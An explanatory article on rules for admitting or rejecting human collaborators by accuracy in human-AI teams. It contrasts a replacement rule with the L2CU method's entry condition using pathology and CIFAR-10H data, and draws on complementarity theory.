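# Accuracy-based entry conditions in human-AI teaming: rules for admitting, rejecting or replacing a human collaborator

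## What it means to admit or reject a human by accuracy

An accuracy-based entry condition is one kind of rule for deciding whether a person works with a given AI model on a task such as reading medical images or labeling data. Before joint work begins, the person and the model complete the same test set with known right answers, and the rule compares how many items each gets right. There are two such rules, and they give opposite results on the same scores.

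Spitz tumors are skin growths, mostly benign, that can be hard to tell from melanoma under the microscope. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, Lucassen, Romers and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists, each with at least five years' experience in skin pathology, to tell the two apart in 100 cases. The pathologists saw one scanned slide and some clinical information for each case, and a classifier labeled the same slides. The classifier got 89 right, and the pathologists got 81, 79, 76 and 71. The study only compared these scores, but suppose a hospital wanted to use them to decide whether the pathologist who got 81 right should read such slides together with the classifier.

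### What the hospital would measure

Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly. To compare two accuracies fairly, the hospital needs a clean validation set, meaning items with trusted correct answers that the developers keep out of both the model's training and the final test of the team. In the Spitz study, tissue stains and genetic tests had confirmed the type of tumor in each case, so the answers did not rest on anyone's reading of the slide alone. Other datasets have weaker evidence for their answers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard Sample Aware Noise Robust Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, built the test set of Chaoyang, a collection of colon tissue images, from the images on which three pathologists agreed, which excludes those that divide experts.

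The hospital cannot tell from two accuracies whether the person and the model fail on the same items. It needs a joint correctness table, which sorts the items into those that both got right, only the human got right, only the model got right, and both got wrong. Lucassen and colleagues report accuracies and a p value for each pathologist, which are enough to work out the table. They used McNemar's exact test, which uses only the cases on which exactly one of the pair was right. For the pathologist who scored 81, a gap of eight cases and a p value of 0.39 (after a correction for making four comparisons) fit only one split, in which the model alone was right on 13 cases and the pathologist alone was right on 5. The same arithmetic works for the pathologist who scored 76.

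| Outcome on the 100 cases | Pathologist who scored 81 | Pathologist who scored 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 68 |
| Only the pathologist right | 5 | 8 |
| Only the model right | 13 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 3 |

The pathologist with the lower score appears to have more to offer this model. Of the 11 cases the model got wrong, that pathologist got 8 right and the higher scorer got 5. The higher scorer's errors overlap more with the model's, so their error correlation is higher. With counts this small, the difference could easily be luck. But an accuracy-based entry condition would not detect such a difference even with ten thousand cases, because it uses only each pathologist's total score.

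The usual hope for such a team is complementarity, meaning that the team is more accurate than the better of its members working alone:

team accuracy > max(human accuracy, model accuracy)

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use this standard and also call it synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the same condition in terms of loss, a numerical penalty for errors, and requires the team's loss to be strictly lower than that of each member. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two classes to choose from, a team may settle on one that neither the human nor the AI proposed at first.

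In one study that Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with the answer of a simulated AI in view. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI's answer, while the AI by itself was right 80% of the time. The AI's answers made the radiologists more accurate, but the team was still less accurate than the AI alone, so the result does not meet the definition of complementarity.

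### Two rules in opposite directions

A result like the MRI one is the natural argument for the replacement rule, the entry condition that sets the human aside when the model scores higher. Most people would probably think of this rule first. Its reasoning is that a weaker reader shouldn't interfere with a model that is right more often.

Theory gives the rule some support. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some evidence of their own, receives an AI's recommendation, and treats the two as independent even where both draw on the same facts. For example, a doctor who adds a test result to a recommendation that already includes it counts that result twice. In the model, if the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually does better than the person with the AI. The point at which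 this happens depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has, not only on which of the two is more accurate. When the overlap is low, there is a range in which the assisted person does better than either alone, and a replacement rule based only on the two accuracy scores could lose that gain.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses the opposite rule, admitting a person only when the model scores higher than that person on the validation set. It trains a model to take a person's label as an input alongside the image and return a joint answer, an approach known as learning to complement. The rule rejects anyone who matches or beats the model because Pitawela and colleagues had found that the joint model could make a near-perfect expert slightly worse. The framework of Amin and colleagues also allows for this problem, since it includes conditions in which a weak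 AI harms the person who consults it and the best policy is to withhold the AI.

So the replacement rule protects the model's accuracy from a weaker human, and the L2CU rule protects a strong human from a weaker model.

| Human's score compared with the model's | Who decides under the replacement rule | Who decides under the L2CU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | The model alone; the rule sets the human aside | The joint model, using the human's label as an input; the rule admits the human |
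| Equal | The human and the model together; the human stays | Presumably the human alone; the rule rejects the human |
| Higher | The human and the model together; the human stays | Presumably the human alone; the rule rejects the human |

Pitawela and colleagues never specify who labels the items after a rejection. Presumably the expert works alone, since that fits their purpose best.

All four pathologists in the Spitz study scored below the classifier, so the replacement rule would reject them all and the L2CU rule would admit them all. Rejection under the replacement rule takes the work away from the pathologist, while rejection under the L2CU rule most likely leaves the pathologist in sole charge. A hospital that applied both rules at once would never form a team, because no score satisfies both.

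A single case can decide which row of the table applies. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, the AI correctly sorted 147 of 150 slides into benign and malignant, and the consensus of 11 pathologists was right on 146. On those scores, the replacement rule excludes the pathologists and the L2CU rule admits them. If the AI had misclassified one more slide, the scores would have tied and both outcomes would have reversed. Accuracy also counts every error the same, although the AI's three errors were all false alarms and the pathologists' four were two false alarms and two missed cancers.

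Both rules involve a single decision about each person, whereas in learning to defer, a system chooses case by case between the model's answer and the human's.

### Screening by known answers in crowdsourcing

Testing people on items with known answers before letting them work is much older than either rule. It is routine in crowdsourcing, where a requester posts small tasks on an online platform and pays a large pool of workers, mostly strangers, to do them. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, say such checks are needed because the workers' skills and motivations are unknown and varied.

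*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the two main tools. Gold standard questions have known answers, and requesters usually mix them with ordinary ones so that workers cannot spot them. A qualification test is a set of questions, often gold questions, that a worker must complete before getting access to the task. Platforms combine the two. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, for example, describes a quiz that contributors must pass before they receive any work, then more test questions at intervals while they work.

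The pass mark is usually a fixed number. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a study run on CrowdFlower, required workers to answer at least 70% of the test questions correctly before they could start the main task. Requesters still screen this way. *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing* (2026) admitted only workers with more than 500 approved tasks, an approval rate above 97%, and a certificate available only through the project's own tests.

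There is some evidence that screening gives requesters more accurate labels. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had faced a difficult qualification test later labelled more accurately, whether the task was difficult or easy. However, *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) objects that workers who fail a screening have worked for nothing.

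An entry condition in human-AI teaming tests workers as a crowdsourcing quiz does, but replaces the fixed pass mark with the model's score. A worker whose accuracy stays at 85% passes a quiz with a 70% pass mark every year. Under the replacement rule, that worker is admitted when the model scores 80% but rejected once an upgrade raises the model's score to 90%. Under the L2CU rule, the same worker is admitted only after the upgrade. As models improve, the replacement rule therefore admits fewer people and the L2CU rule admits more. The replacement rule is more like the crowdsourcing quiz, since both keep the high scorers.

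### Supplying answers, checking them, and having the authority to stop

Crowdsourcing also divides labor in a way that does not carry over to a hospital. Workers supply answers, while the requester designs the task and may evaluate the results. A worker who fails the quiz therefore loses only the chance to supply answers. A pathologist may read the slide, check the classifier's reading, and overrule the classifier or stop using it. If the hospital turns that pathologist away because a score of 81 is below 89, it also loses the pathologist's checking and authority over the classifier, even though the 100 slides tested only reading.

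Checking an AI's answer is a different skill from answering, and people who answer equally well can differ widely in how well they check. Campagner and colleagues recorded, for each case, the clinician's first judgment, the AI's answer and the clinician's final decision. Unaided, the radiologists in the knee MRI study were right 76% of the time, and endoscopists in another dataset, who diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips, were right 77% of the time. An accuracy test would barely distinguish the two groups. Yet when the AI disagreed with them, the radiologists mostly kept to their own view, whether or not it was correct. When the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the radiologists switched to the right answer in 46 of 284 readings (16%) and the endoscopists in 827 of 1,078 (77%). When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologists kept the right answer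 91% of the time and the endoscopists 64%.

These figures show that people with nearly the same unaided accuracy can behave very differently once they see a model's answer. The endoscopists ended at 80%, above both their unaided 77% and the AI's 73%, which is complementarity, while the radiologists ended below their AI. The figures do not rank the two groups, because the tasks and the AI systems differed.

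A labeling test is even further from measuring authority. Human oversight is people's standing power to monitor, question, override or stop a system. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reviews a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilization while the photographer still controls the picture. Similarly, a hospital could let the classifier label most slides while a pathologist keeps the power to reverse a label or switch the classifier off. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer prevention, considers decision support and triage closer to practical use than fully autonomous diagnosis, partly because they preserve the pathologist's oversight.

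Admission does not guarantee authority either. A person admitted under the L2CU rule supplies a label, but the joint model then issues the final one, which may differ. The expert whom the rule rejects presumably goes on working alone, and so decides the final label for every item.

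## The entry condition in L2CU, step by step

L2CU stands for "learning to complement unseen users", meaning people whose labels were not used in training. Pitawela and colleagues published it in IEEE Access in 2025. The method suits a common situation in labeling work, where a developer has many images labeled by many people, with plenty of mistakes and no answer key, and wants a model that can later work with someone new. L2CU applies the entry condition only after it has trained its models and identified what kinds of mistakes the new person makes.

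### Training the joint model

L2CU first uses an existing tool, Crowdlab, to estimate the correct label for each training image. Crowdlab takes the majority vote of the people who labeled each image and trains a classifier on those votes. It then combines the classifier's prediction with the individual labels, giving more weight to the sources it estimates to be more reliable. L2CU treats the resulting consensus label as correct throughout training.

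L2CU then groups the annotators by the mistakes they make. It drops anyone with fewer than 20 labels in at least one class of image. For each remaining annotator, it picks 20 labels at random from each class and joins them into one list, which has 200 entries if there are ten classes. The fuzzy K-means algorithm sorts the lists into clusters, and each cluster becomes an annotator profile.

Pitawela and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They simulated annotators who confused airplanes with birds, horses with deer, or trucks with automobiles, and the algorithm recovered the three groups. Real annotators are harder to separate. The silhouette score, which is close to 1 for distinct clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.34 in the simulation but only 0.01 for real annotators labeling the same kind of image.

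For each profile, L2CU counts how often its members give each label to each class. These shares make up a label transition matrix:

T(c, n) = share of the profile's labels for class c that are n

If the members of a profile labeled 400 horses and called 100 of them deer, the matrix entry for horse and deer is 0.25. The members have labeled only some of the images, so L2CU uses the matrix to generate more labels. For each horse, it draws new labels that each have a 25% chance of being "deer". In one experiment, the joint system was right 61.5% of the time without the extra labels and 98.0% with one extra label per image.

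L2CU then trains a joint model for each profile. The model takes an image x and a human label y:

m(x, y) = d(f(x) ⊕ h(y))

The base model f is an ordinary image classifier that gives each class a score. The label encoder h is a small neural network that turns the human's label into a second set of scores, and ⊕ joins the two sets end to end. The decision model d, another small network, turns the combined scores into a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the team's answer. Training mainly rewards the joint model for matching the consensus label. A second term, weighted 0.1, rewards it when its answer, passed through the transition matrix, predicts the human's label.

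The joint model can therefore treat the same label differently for different profiles. If people in a profile often call horses deer, the label "deer" from one of them is weak evidence and the model should rely more on the image, though the same person's "ship" labels may be very reliable. The person never sees the model's answer, so the method doesn't use any skill they may have at checking it.

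### Profiling and admitting a new user

A new user first labels a clean validation set of 20 images per class, which is 200 images for a ten-class dataset and 80 for Chaoyang, the four-class colon tissue dataset. A support vector machine, an algorithm that learns the boundaries between groups, then picks the profile that best fits the user's labels.

L2CU then applies its entry condition to the same labels. According to the paper, the joint model is "paired with the test user if the base model outperforms the user"; otherwise "the user is rejected".

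This is the reverse of the replacement rule, which would keep a user who beat the base model.

The rule compares the user with the base model, although the user would work with the joint model. Developers could test the joint model too, with almost no extra work, because they already have the user's label for every validation image and would only need to feed those labels in. This would directly measure whether the joint model made this user's answers better or worse, though a small test would still miss small changes.

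### Why the rule turns away strong users

Pitawela and colleagues added the entry condition because of a near-perfect expert, a pathologist in the Chaoyang data. The joint model lowered the accuracy of this pathologist's labels from 99.6% to 99.3%, which on a test set of 2,059 images is an increase from roughly 8 errors to 14.

They also cite *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) as theoretical support for the claim that a joint system improves on a person only if the model is better than that person. That seems to be a misreading, since Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an algorithm less accurate than a person can still make the combination more accurate.

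Experiments with real labels also suggest that the rule rejects too many people. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of labels from 2,571 online workers who each labeled 200 CIFAR-10 images. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) combined these labels with the output of four image classifiers, using a simpler method than L2CU. For each class, the method multiplies the classifier's probability, corrected for overconfidence, by the rate at which people give the observed label to images of that class. It then chooses the class with the highest product.

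| Classifier | Human's error rate | Classifier's error rate | Combined error rate | L2CU rule | Replacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 4.62% | 11.28% | 3.83% | Rejects the human | Keeps the human |
| ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.78% | Rejects the human | Keeps the human |
| PreResNet-164 | 4.62% | 5.00% | 2.43% | Rejects the human | Keeps the human |
| DenseNet | 4.62% | 3.25% | 2.01% | Admits the human | Sets the human aside |

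The last two columns show the result of applying each rule to these error rates. The combination made fewer errors than either the human or the classifier alone in every row, so each rule would have raised the error rate wherever it left one of them working alone. With the three weaker classifiers, the L2CU rule would have left the human working alone, with an error rate of 4.62%. With DenseNet, the replacement rule would have left the classifier working alone, with an error rate of 3.25%.

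The "human" here is a composite, because the experiment used one randomly chosen worker's label for each image. Kerrigan and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the combination to individual workers.

So a model can help a person without being more accurate than they are. But the Chaoyang expert was right 99.6% of the time, which left almost no errors for a model to correct.

### Results for the users it admitted

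Pitawela and colleagues tested L2CU on four datasets with labels from real people. These include CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H, which contain labels for CIFAR-10 images, and Fashion-MNIST-H, which contains labels for small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Users admitted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 80 of 80 | 83.6% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
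| CIFAR-10H | 2,022 of 2,571 | 94.0% | 99.3% | 93.9% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 182 of 183 | 66.2% | 87.8% | 75.8% | 7.3% |
| Chaoyang | 2 of 3 | 85.8% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 4.5% |

The last two columns show what the paper calls alteration rates. The positive alteration rate, A₊, is the share of a user's wrong labels that the joint model corrects. The negative alteration rate, A₋, is the share of a user's right labels that it changes to wrong ones. Both are averages over the admitted users. If a user has accuracy a, then

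accuracy after = a(1 − A₋) + (1 − a)A₊

This gives 99.3% for CIFAR-10H, as reported, but 95.7% for Chaoyang, where the reported figure is 98.8%. Differences between the two experts are too small to explain the gap, so at least one of the Chaoyang figures must be wrong.

On all four datasets, every admitted user improved. But the results leave out the people the rule rejected, except in a comparison with other methods on Chaoyang, which includes all three experts. Their average accuracy was 99.1%, slightly higher than for the two admitted experts alone, because the rejected expert was already so accurate. Leaving out rejected users therefore doesn't seem to inflate average accuracy, but it does make the record of improvement look better, since the rejected Chaoyang expert got worse. The paper gives no results for the 549 workers rejected on CIFAR-10H.

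The alteration rates allow a rough guess at how those workers would have done. A user gains from the joint model as long as the labels it corrects outnumber the labels it spoils, which is true when

a < A₊ / (A₊ + A₋)

With the CIFAR-10H rates, the break-even accuracy is about 99.6%. The base model's accuracy on that dataset was about 97%, so the rule starts rejecting people well below the point where the joint model would be expected to lower their accuracy. If the same rates applied to a worker who was right 98% of the time, the joint model would raise that worker's accuracy to about 99.5%, but the L2CU rule would probably reject them.

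The rates might be different for the rejected workers. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system, could have settled this, but none of the eight that Pitawela and colleagues ran removed the entry condition or changed its threshold. They varied the joint model's components, the number of extra labels, the noise in the labels, the base model, the number of profiles, the weight in the training loss and the way of assigning users to profiles, and they also deliberately assigned users to the wrong profiles.

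The L2CU experiments show that passing the entry condition does not guarantee improvement. All 80 test users on CIFAR-10N passed, but 11 failed to improve when L2CU used a single joint model for everyone instead of one per profile, and 29 failed to improve when it gave users the joint model of a wrong profile. The users' own accuracy was the same in every version, so a test of accuracy alone could not have predicted who would benefit. The benefit depended heavily on whether the joint model suited the users' mistakes.

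### What the replacement rule would have lost

On CIFAR-10H, the admitted users were right 94.0% of the time and the base model 97.1%, so under the replacement rule the model would work alone. Pitawela and colleagues report how often each combination of human, base model and joint model was right. These figures are enough to fill in a joint correctness table and show what the joint model did with each kind of case.

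| Human and base model alone | Share of cases | Joint model right | Joint model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 91.35% | 91.35% | 0.00% |
| Only the human right | 2.65% | 2.26% | 0.39% |
| Only the base model right | 5.78% | 5.59% | 0.19% |
| Both wrong | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| All cases | 100% | 99.25% | 0.75% |

Out of 10,000 cases, the base model alone would make 287 errors and the joint model 75. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 265 cases that the human got right and the base model got wrong. The joint model got 226 of these right. It also got 5 cases right that both the human and the base model had missed, which is possible because there are ten classes to choose from. But it got 19 cases wrong that the base model had right.

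The replacement rule would have excluded these people, lowering accuracy by about two percentage points and leaving almost four times as many errors. They were less accurate than the base model by about three points on average, but they complemented it because they were usually right when it was wrong.

The paper gives the same breakdown for the other three datasets, but the human accuracies in those breakdowns contradict the ones reported elsewhere. For CIFAR-10N, for example, the breakdown implies a human accuracy of 94.6%, while the main results report 83.6%. Only the CIFAR-10H figures are consistent enough to use.

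### The test users' mistakes were simulated

The size of the two-point gain depends on simulated labels. Each CIFAR-10H worker had labeled only 200 images, but the test used 9,800. Pitawela and colleagues therefore calculated how often each worker gave each label to each class, then drew random labels at those rates for the whole test set. If a worker had labeled 2 of 20 cats as dogs, the simulated worker would label about 98 of the 980 cats in the test set as dogs. Those 98 would be chosen at random, so a sharp picture of a cat was as likely to get the wrong label as a blurry one.

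People's labeling mistakes depend on the particular image as well as its class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, using the CIFAR-10N labels they had collected. They divided the images of each class into five clusters by visual similarity, then compared how people mislabeled each cluster with simulated labels that had the same class-level error rates. The human mistakes differed from cluster to cluster, while the simulated ones barely did, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Wei and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. L2CU trains on CIFAR-10N but assumes that mistakes depend only on the class.

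The shortcut favors the joint model because a simulated worker is as reliable on a hard picture of a cat as on an easy one. The worker's label therefore helps most on the pictures the base model is likely to get wrong. A real worker is more likely to make mistakes on those same pictures, for example when they are blurry.

The joint correctness table shows the effect. If the human's and the base model's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 6.0% × 2.9%, or about 0.17%, of cases. In the table, both are wrong in 0.22% of cases, only about 0.05 percentage points more than chance would predict.

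Labels from real people gave a smaller gain. With DenseNet, the one classifier that was more accurate than the human, Kerrigan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 3.25% to 2.01% by adding a person's label. That removed 38% of the classifier's errors, while L2CU removed about 74% of its base model's. Kerrigan and colleagues also used a simpler method, so the simulated labels may not explain the whole difference. The replacement rule would still have lowered accuracy with real people, though perhaps by closer to one percentage point than two.

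Kerrigan and colleagues also checked whether real people and classifiers tend to fail on the same CIFAR-10H images and found little sign that they do. If that is right, the simulation does less harm than it appears to. The conditional mutual information between the person's and the classifier's answers was between 0.03 and 0.04, where zero means that one answer gives no information about the other once the true class is known.

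However, this measure stays small whenever errors are rare. If a person is wrong on 5% of images and a classifier on 3%, and half of the classifier's errors are on images the person also gets wrong, the measure would be only about 0.04. So their result doesn't rule out a substantial overlap in errors.

The simulation also makes the entry condition look more dependable than it would be in practice. On CIFAR-10H, the same 200 labels determined both a worker's profile and the error rates of that worker's simulated test labels. A worker who got 198 of 200 right partly through luck was then simulated as being right about 99% of the time. In real use, a lucky worker's accuracy would tend to fall after those 200 labels, and some admissions and rejections would turn out to be mistakes.

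In the Chaoyang experiment, the three test users were the same pathologists whose labels trained the system, so they were not really unseen. Their test labels were also simulated, based on how often each of them agreed with the consensus. The 99.6% expert's score therefore partly reflects agreement with a consensus that included the expert's own labels.

Real labels would not have worked here either. Zhu and colleagues built Chaoyang's test set from images on which three pathologists agreed, and L2CU's validation images come from that set. If the real labels came from the same three pathologists, each would have scored 100%. No base model can outperform that, so the L2CU rule would have rejected all three.

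## What two accuracy scores say about a team

In one simple case, two accuracy scores are enough to determine who should decide. Real teams rarely fit this case, and the differences show what an entry condition can miss.

### When comparing scores is enough

Suppose a case has only two possible answers, such as melanoma and Spitz tumor, and the two are equally common. Suppose also that the joint correctness table is the same for both, so neither the pathologist nor the classifier recognizes one better than the other. A combiner, which could be a person or a program, turns their two answers into one team answer and has no other information about the case.

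If the two agree, the combiner should accept their answer. When each is right more than half the time, their accuracies add up to more than 100%. That sum counts a case twice if both got it right, once if only one did, and not at all if neither did, so it can exceed 100% only if both are right more often than both are wrong. Campagner and colleagues use the same principle as a constraint on combiners, called Agreement.

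If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two answers. So the combiner should follow whichever is right in more of the disagreements. The accuracy scores show which one that is:

human accuracy = share both right + share only human right

model accuracy = share both right + share only model right

model accuracy − human accuracy = share only model right − share only human right

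The best policy is therefore to follow the higher scorer every time, and the team can never be more accurate than that scorer alone.

Error correlation does not change this result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a 2026 paper, measures the overlap in errors as excess joint error, the share of cases the human and the model both got wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. The excess is 3.9 percentage points (6% against an expected 2.1%) for the Spitz pathologist who scored 81 and 0.4 points (3% against 2.6%) for the one who scored 76. If the conditions above held, the best combiner would still follow the classifier in both teams and get 89 cases right. When the two accuracies are fixed, each additional case that both get wrong means one fewer that only the human gets right and one fewer that only the model gets right, so the difference between those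 two counts stays the same.

In this setting, neither entry condition lowers accuracy, because under both rules the more accurate of the human and the model decides every case. When the model scores higher, it works alone under the replacement rule, while the L2CU rule admits a human whose label a well-trained joint model would learn to ignore. When the human scores higher, the replacement rule keeps a team that should always follow the human, and the L2CU rule presumably leaves the human working alone.

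### Where the comparison breaks down

The result fails once the combiner can tell some disagreements from others. It can then sort them into groups and follow the human in any group where the human is usually right. Compared with always following the model, it gains

Σ max(0, share only human right − share only model right),

where the sum runs over the groups. Two accuracy scores cannot show whether this sum is zero.

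When the pathologist and the classifier disagree, the classifier's confidence is one way to decide which to follow. The pathologist who scored 81 disagreed with the classifier on 18 cases, and the classifier was right on 13 of them. Suppose the classifier had marked 6 of the 18 as uncertain, and the pathologist was right on 4 of those 6. A combiner that followed the pathologist on the uncertain cases and the classifier on the rest would get 91 cases right instead of the classifier's 89. A combiner could also use features of the case. If those six slides had all come from an old scanner, it could follow the pathologist on slides from that scanner, even without any confidence scores.

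*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of this kind on a task with two possible answers. The researchers showed neuroscience experts two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real and how confident they were. Three Llama 2 language models were slightly more accurate than the experts on the same task. A logistic regression combined the answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Adding a person to any model or group of models improved accuracy. The researchers avoided the strongest models available because people might have nothing to add to a far better partner.

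Because confidence matters, the more accurate of two models is sometimes the worse partner. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive the accuracy of a team that follows the person whenever the model's confidence is low enough to make the person the better bet. The result depends partly on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their formula gives the following results for a person who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case:

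| Model's accuracy | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 64% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 92% | 90.9% |

The L2CU rule would admit this person to work with the 85% model, for a gain of one point over the model alone. It would reject the same person for the 80% model, where teamwork would add almost eleven points. The replacement rule would keep the person with the 80% model but lose the one-point gain with the 85% model. The calculation assumes that the person's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Li and Steyvers also tested a version with varying human confidence, using labels from real people and 20 image classifiers. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the combinations' actual accuracy.

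The comparison can also fail when the combiner has only the two answers, if one class is rare or errors are more common in one class than in the other. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and raise a false alarm for 1% of the healthy, with independent errors. A single alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two alarms mean an 83% chance. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor or the AI alone would make about 1,029 errors, almost all of them false alarms. A combiner that diagnosed the disease only when both raised the alarm would make about 61. The doctor and the AI are equally accurate, so comparing their scores does not reveal this gain. Campagner and colleagues call this rule Diagnostic Skepticism and suggest that the opposite policy, which accepts an alarm from either, may work better when a disease is common.

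With more than two classes, a disagreement can be useful even when both answers are wrong. For example, a person and a model might classify the same set of animals, with equal numbers of cats, dogs and foxes. Both label every cat and dog correctly, but the person calls every fox a dog and the model calls every fox a cat. Each is right two-thirds of the time. When the person answers "dog" and the model answers "cat", the animal must be a fox, so a combiner that accounts for these errors is always right. The joint correctness table isn't enough to build this combiner either, because it records that both got the foxes wrong but not which wrong answers they gave.

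The method Kerrigan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10H uses class-specific errors and the model's confidence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this method assumes the human's label is independent of the classifier's output once the true class is known.

### How much a weaker partner can add

Steyvers and colleagues worked out how the value of a human-machine pair depends on both accuracy and correlation. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 classes and distorted each to four degrees, which made 4,800 images. Their 145 participants gave 28,997 labels, each with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each trained on the distorted images to four extents, labeled the same images and gave a probability for every class.

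Extra information helped most on the hardest images. At the highest level of distortion, a combiner that used only the two labels was right 63.6% of the time. Accounting for class-specific errors raised this to 67.4%, and adding both sides' confidence raised it to 74.8%.

In their theory, each partner has a score for every possible label, which measures how strongly the evidence supports that label. The network's scores come from its probabilities. The person's scores are hidden and must be inferred from the person's label and confidence rating. For each label, the person's and the network's scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning each score has a bell-shaped spread and the two have a correlation ρ. The right label has a higher average score than the wrong ones.

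Let d_H be the gap between the human's average score for the right label and for a wrong one, in standard deviations, and let d_M be the same gap for the machine. A larger gap means a more accurate partner. The formula for the strength r of the pair, squared and rewritten in these terms, is

r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

The pair is right when its combined score for the right label is higher than its score for every wrong label. With L labels, the probability of this is

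accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx,

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. With two labels this simplifies to Φ(r/√2). Accuracy always rises with r.

For two humans of equal ability, the strength is d_H √(2/(1 + ρ_HH)), where ρ_HH is the correlation between them. If that correlation were 1, the second human would be a copy of the first and the strength would be just d_H. So d_H is the strength of a single human, and d_M is the strength of a single machine. Subtracting d_M² from r² gives what the human adds to the machine:

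gain in squared strength = (d_H − ρ d_M)² / (1 − ρ²)

Because the numerator is a square, the gain can never be negative. For a machine with strength 2 and a human with strength 1, who would be right 92.1% and 76.0% of the time with two labels, it works out as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Gain in squared strength | Strength of the pair | Accuracy with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 94.3% |
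| 0.3 | 0.18 | 2.04 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 2.08 | 92.9% |

The weaker human adds nothing only when ρ is exactly 0.5, the ratio of the two strengths. The human's score is then no more informative than a noisy copy of the machine's. Above 0.5 the human becomes useful again, because the two scores share so much noise that the human's score mainly indicates the machine's errors, and the ideal combiner subtracts it.

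These gains are an upper limit, because the formula assumes a combiner that receives both full sets of scores and weights them perfectly. A person normally supplies only a label, perhaps with a rough confidence rating. At ρ = 0.3, a real combiner could easily lose the ideal gain of half a percentage point.

In the data, the correlation was about 0.4 between people and networks, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. These are correlations between underlying scores, not between errors, although a high value makes shared mistakes more likely. Steyvers and colleagues also used one set of parameters for all 145 people, so the estimates describe an average participant. An entry condition has to be applied to a particular person, whose correlation with the model could be quite different.

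### Whether this theory supports the L2CU rule

The formula is symmetric in the two partners, which confirms that Pitawela and colleagues misread this work when they cited it to support their entry condition. If the human has strength 2 and the machine strength 1, the machine adds exactly as much to the human as the human added to the machine in the table above. The L2CU rule would reject that human at every correlation.

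Steyvers and colleagues count a human-machine pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This is harder than the usual test of beating the pair's better member, because a second human would also improve on the first. To meet the stricter standard, the human and the machine must be fairly close in accuracy, but either one can be ahead.

Their chart of this range uses correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. At these values, a machine adds more to a human than a second human would if the machine's strength is at least 79% of the human's. A human adds more to a machine than a second machine would if the human's strength is at least 72% of the machine's. If there are two labels and the stronger partner is right 92.1% of the time, the weaker partner needs an accuracy of about 86.7% to meet its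 threshold if it is the machine and 84.5% if it is the human.

The problem that led Pitawela and colleagues to add the rule can still occur. An ideal combiner could never have been less accurate than the Chaoyang expert alone, but L2CU's joint model had to learn its weights from imperfect labels. For someone who makes almost no mistakes, a small error in those weights can outweigh any gain from working with the model.

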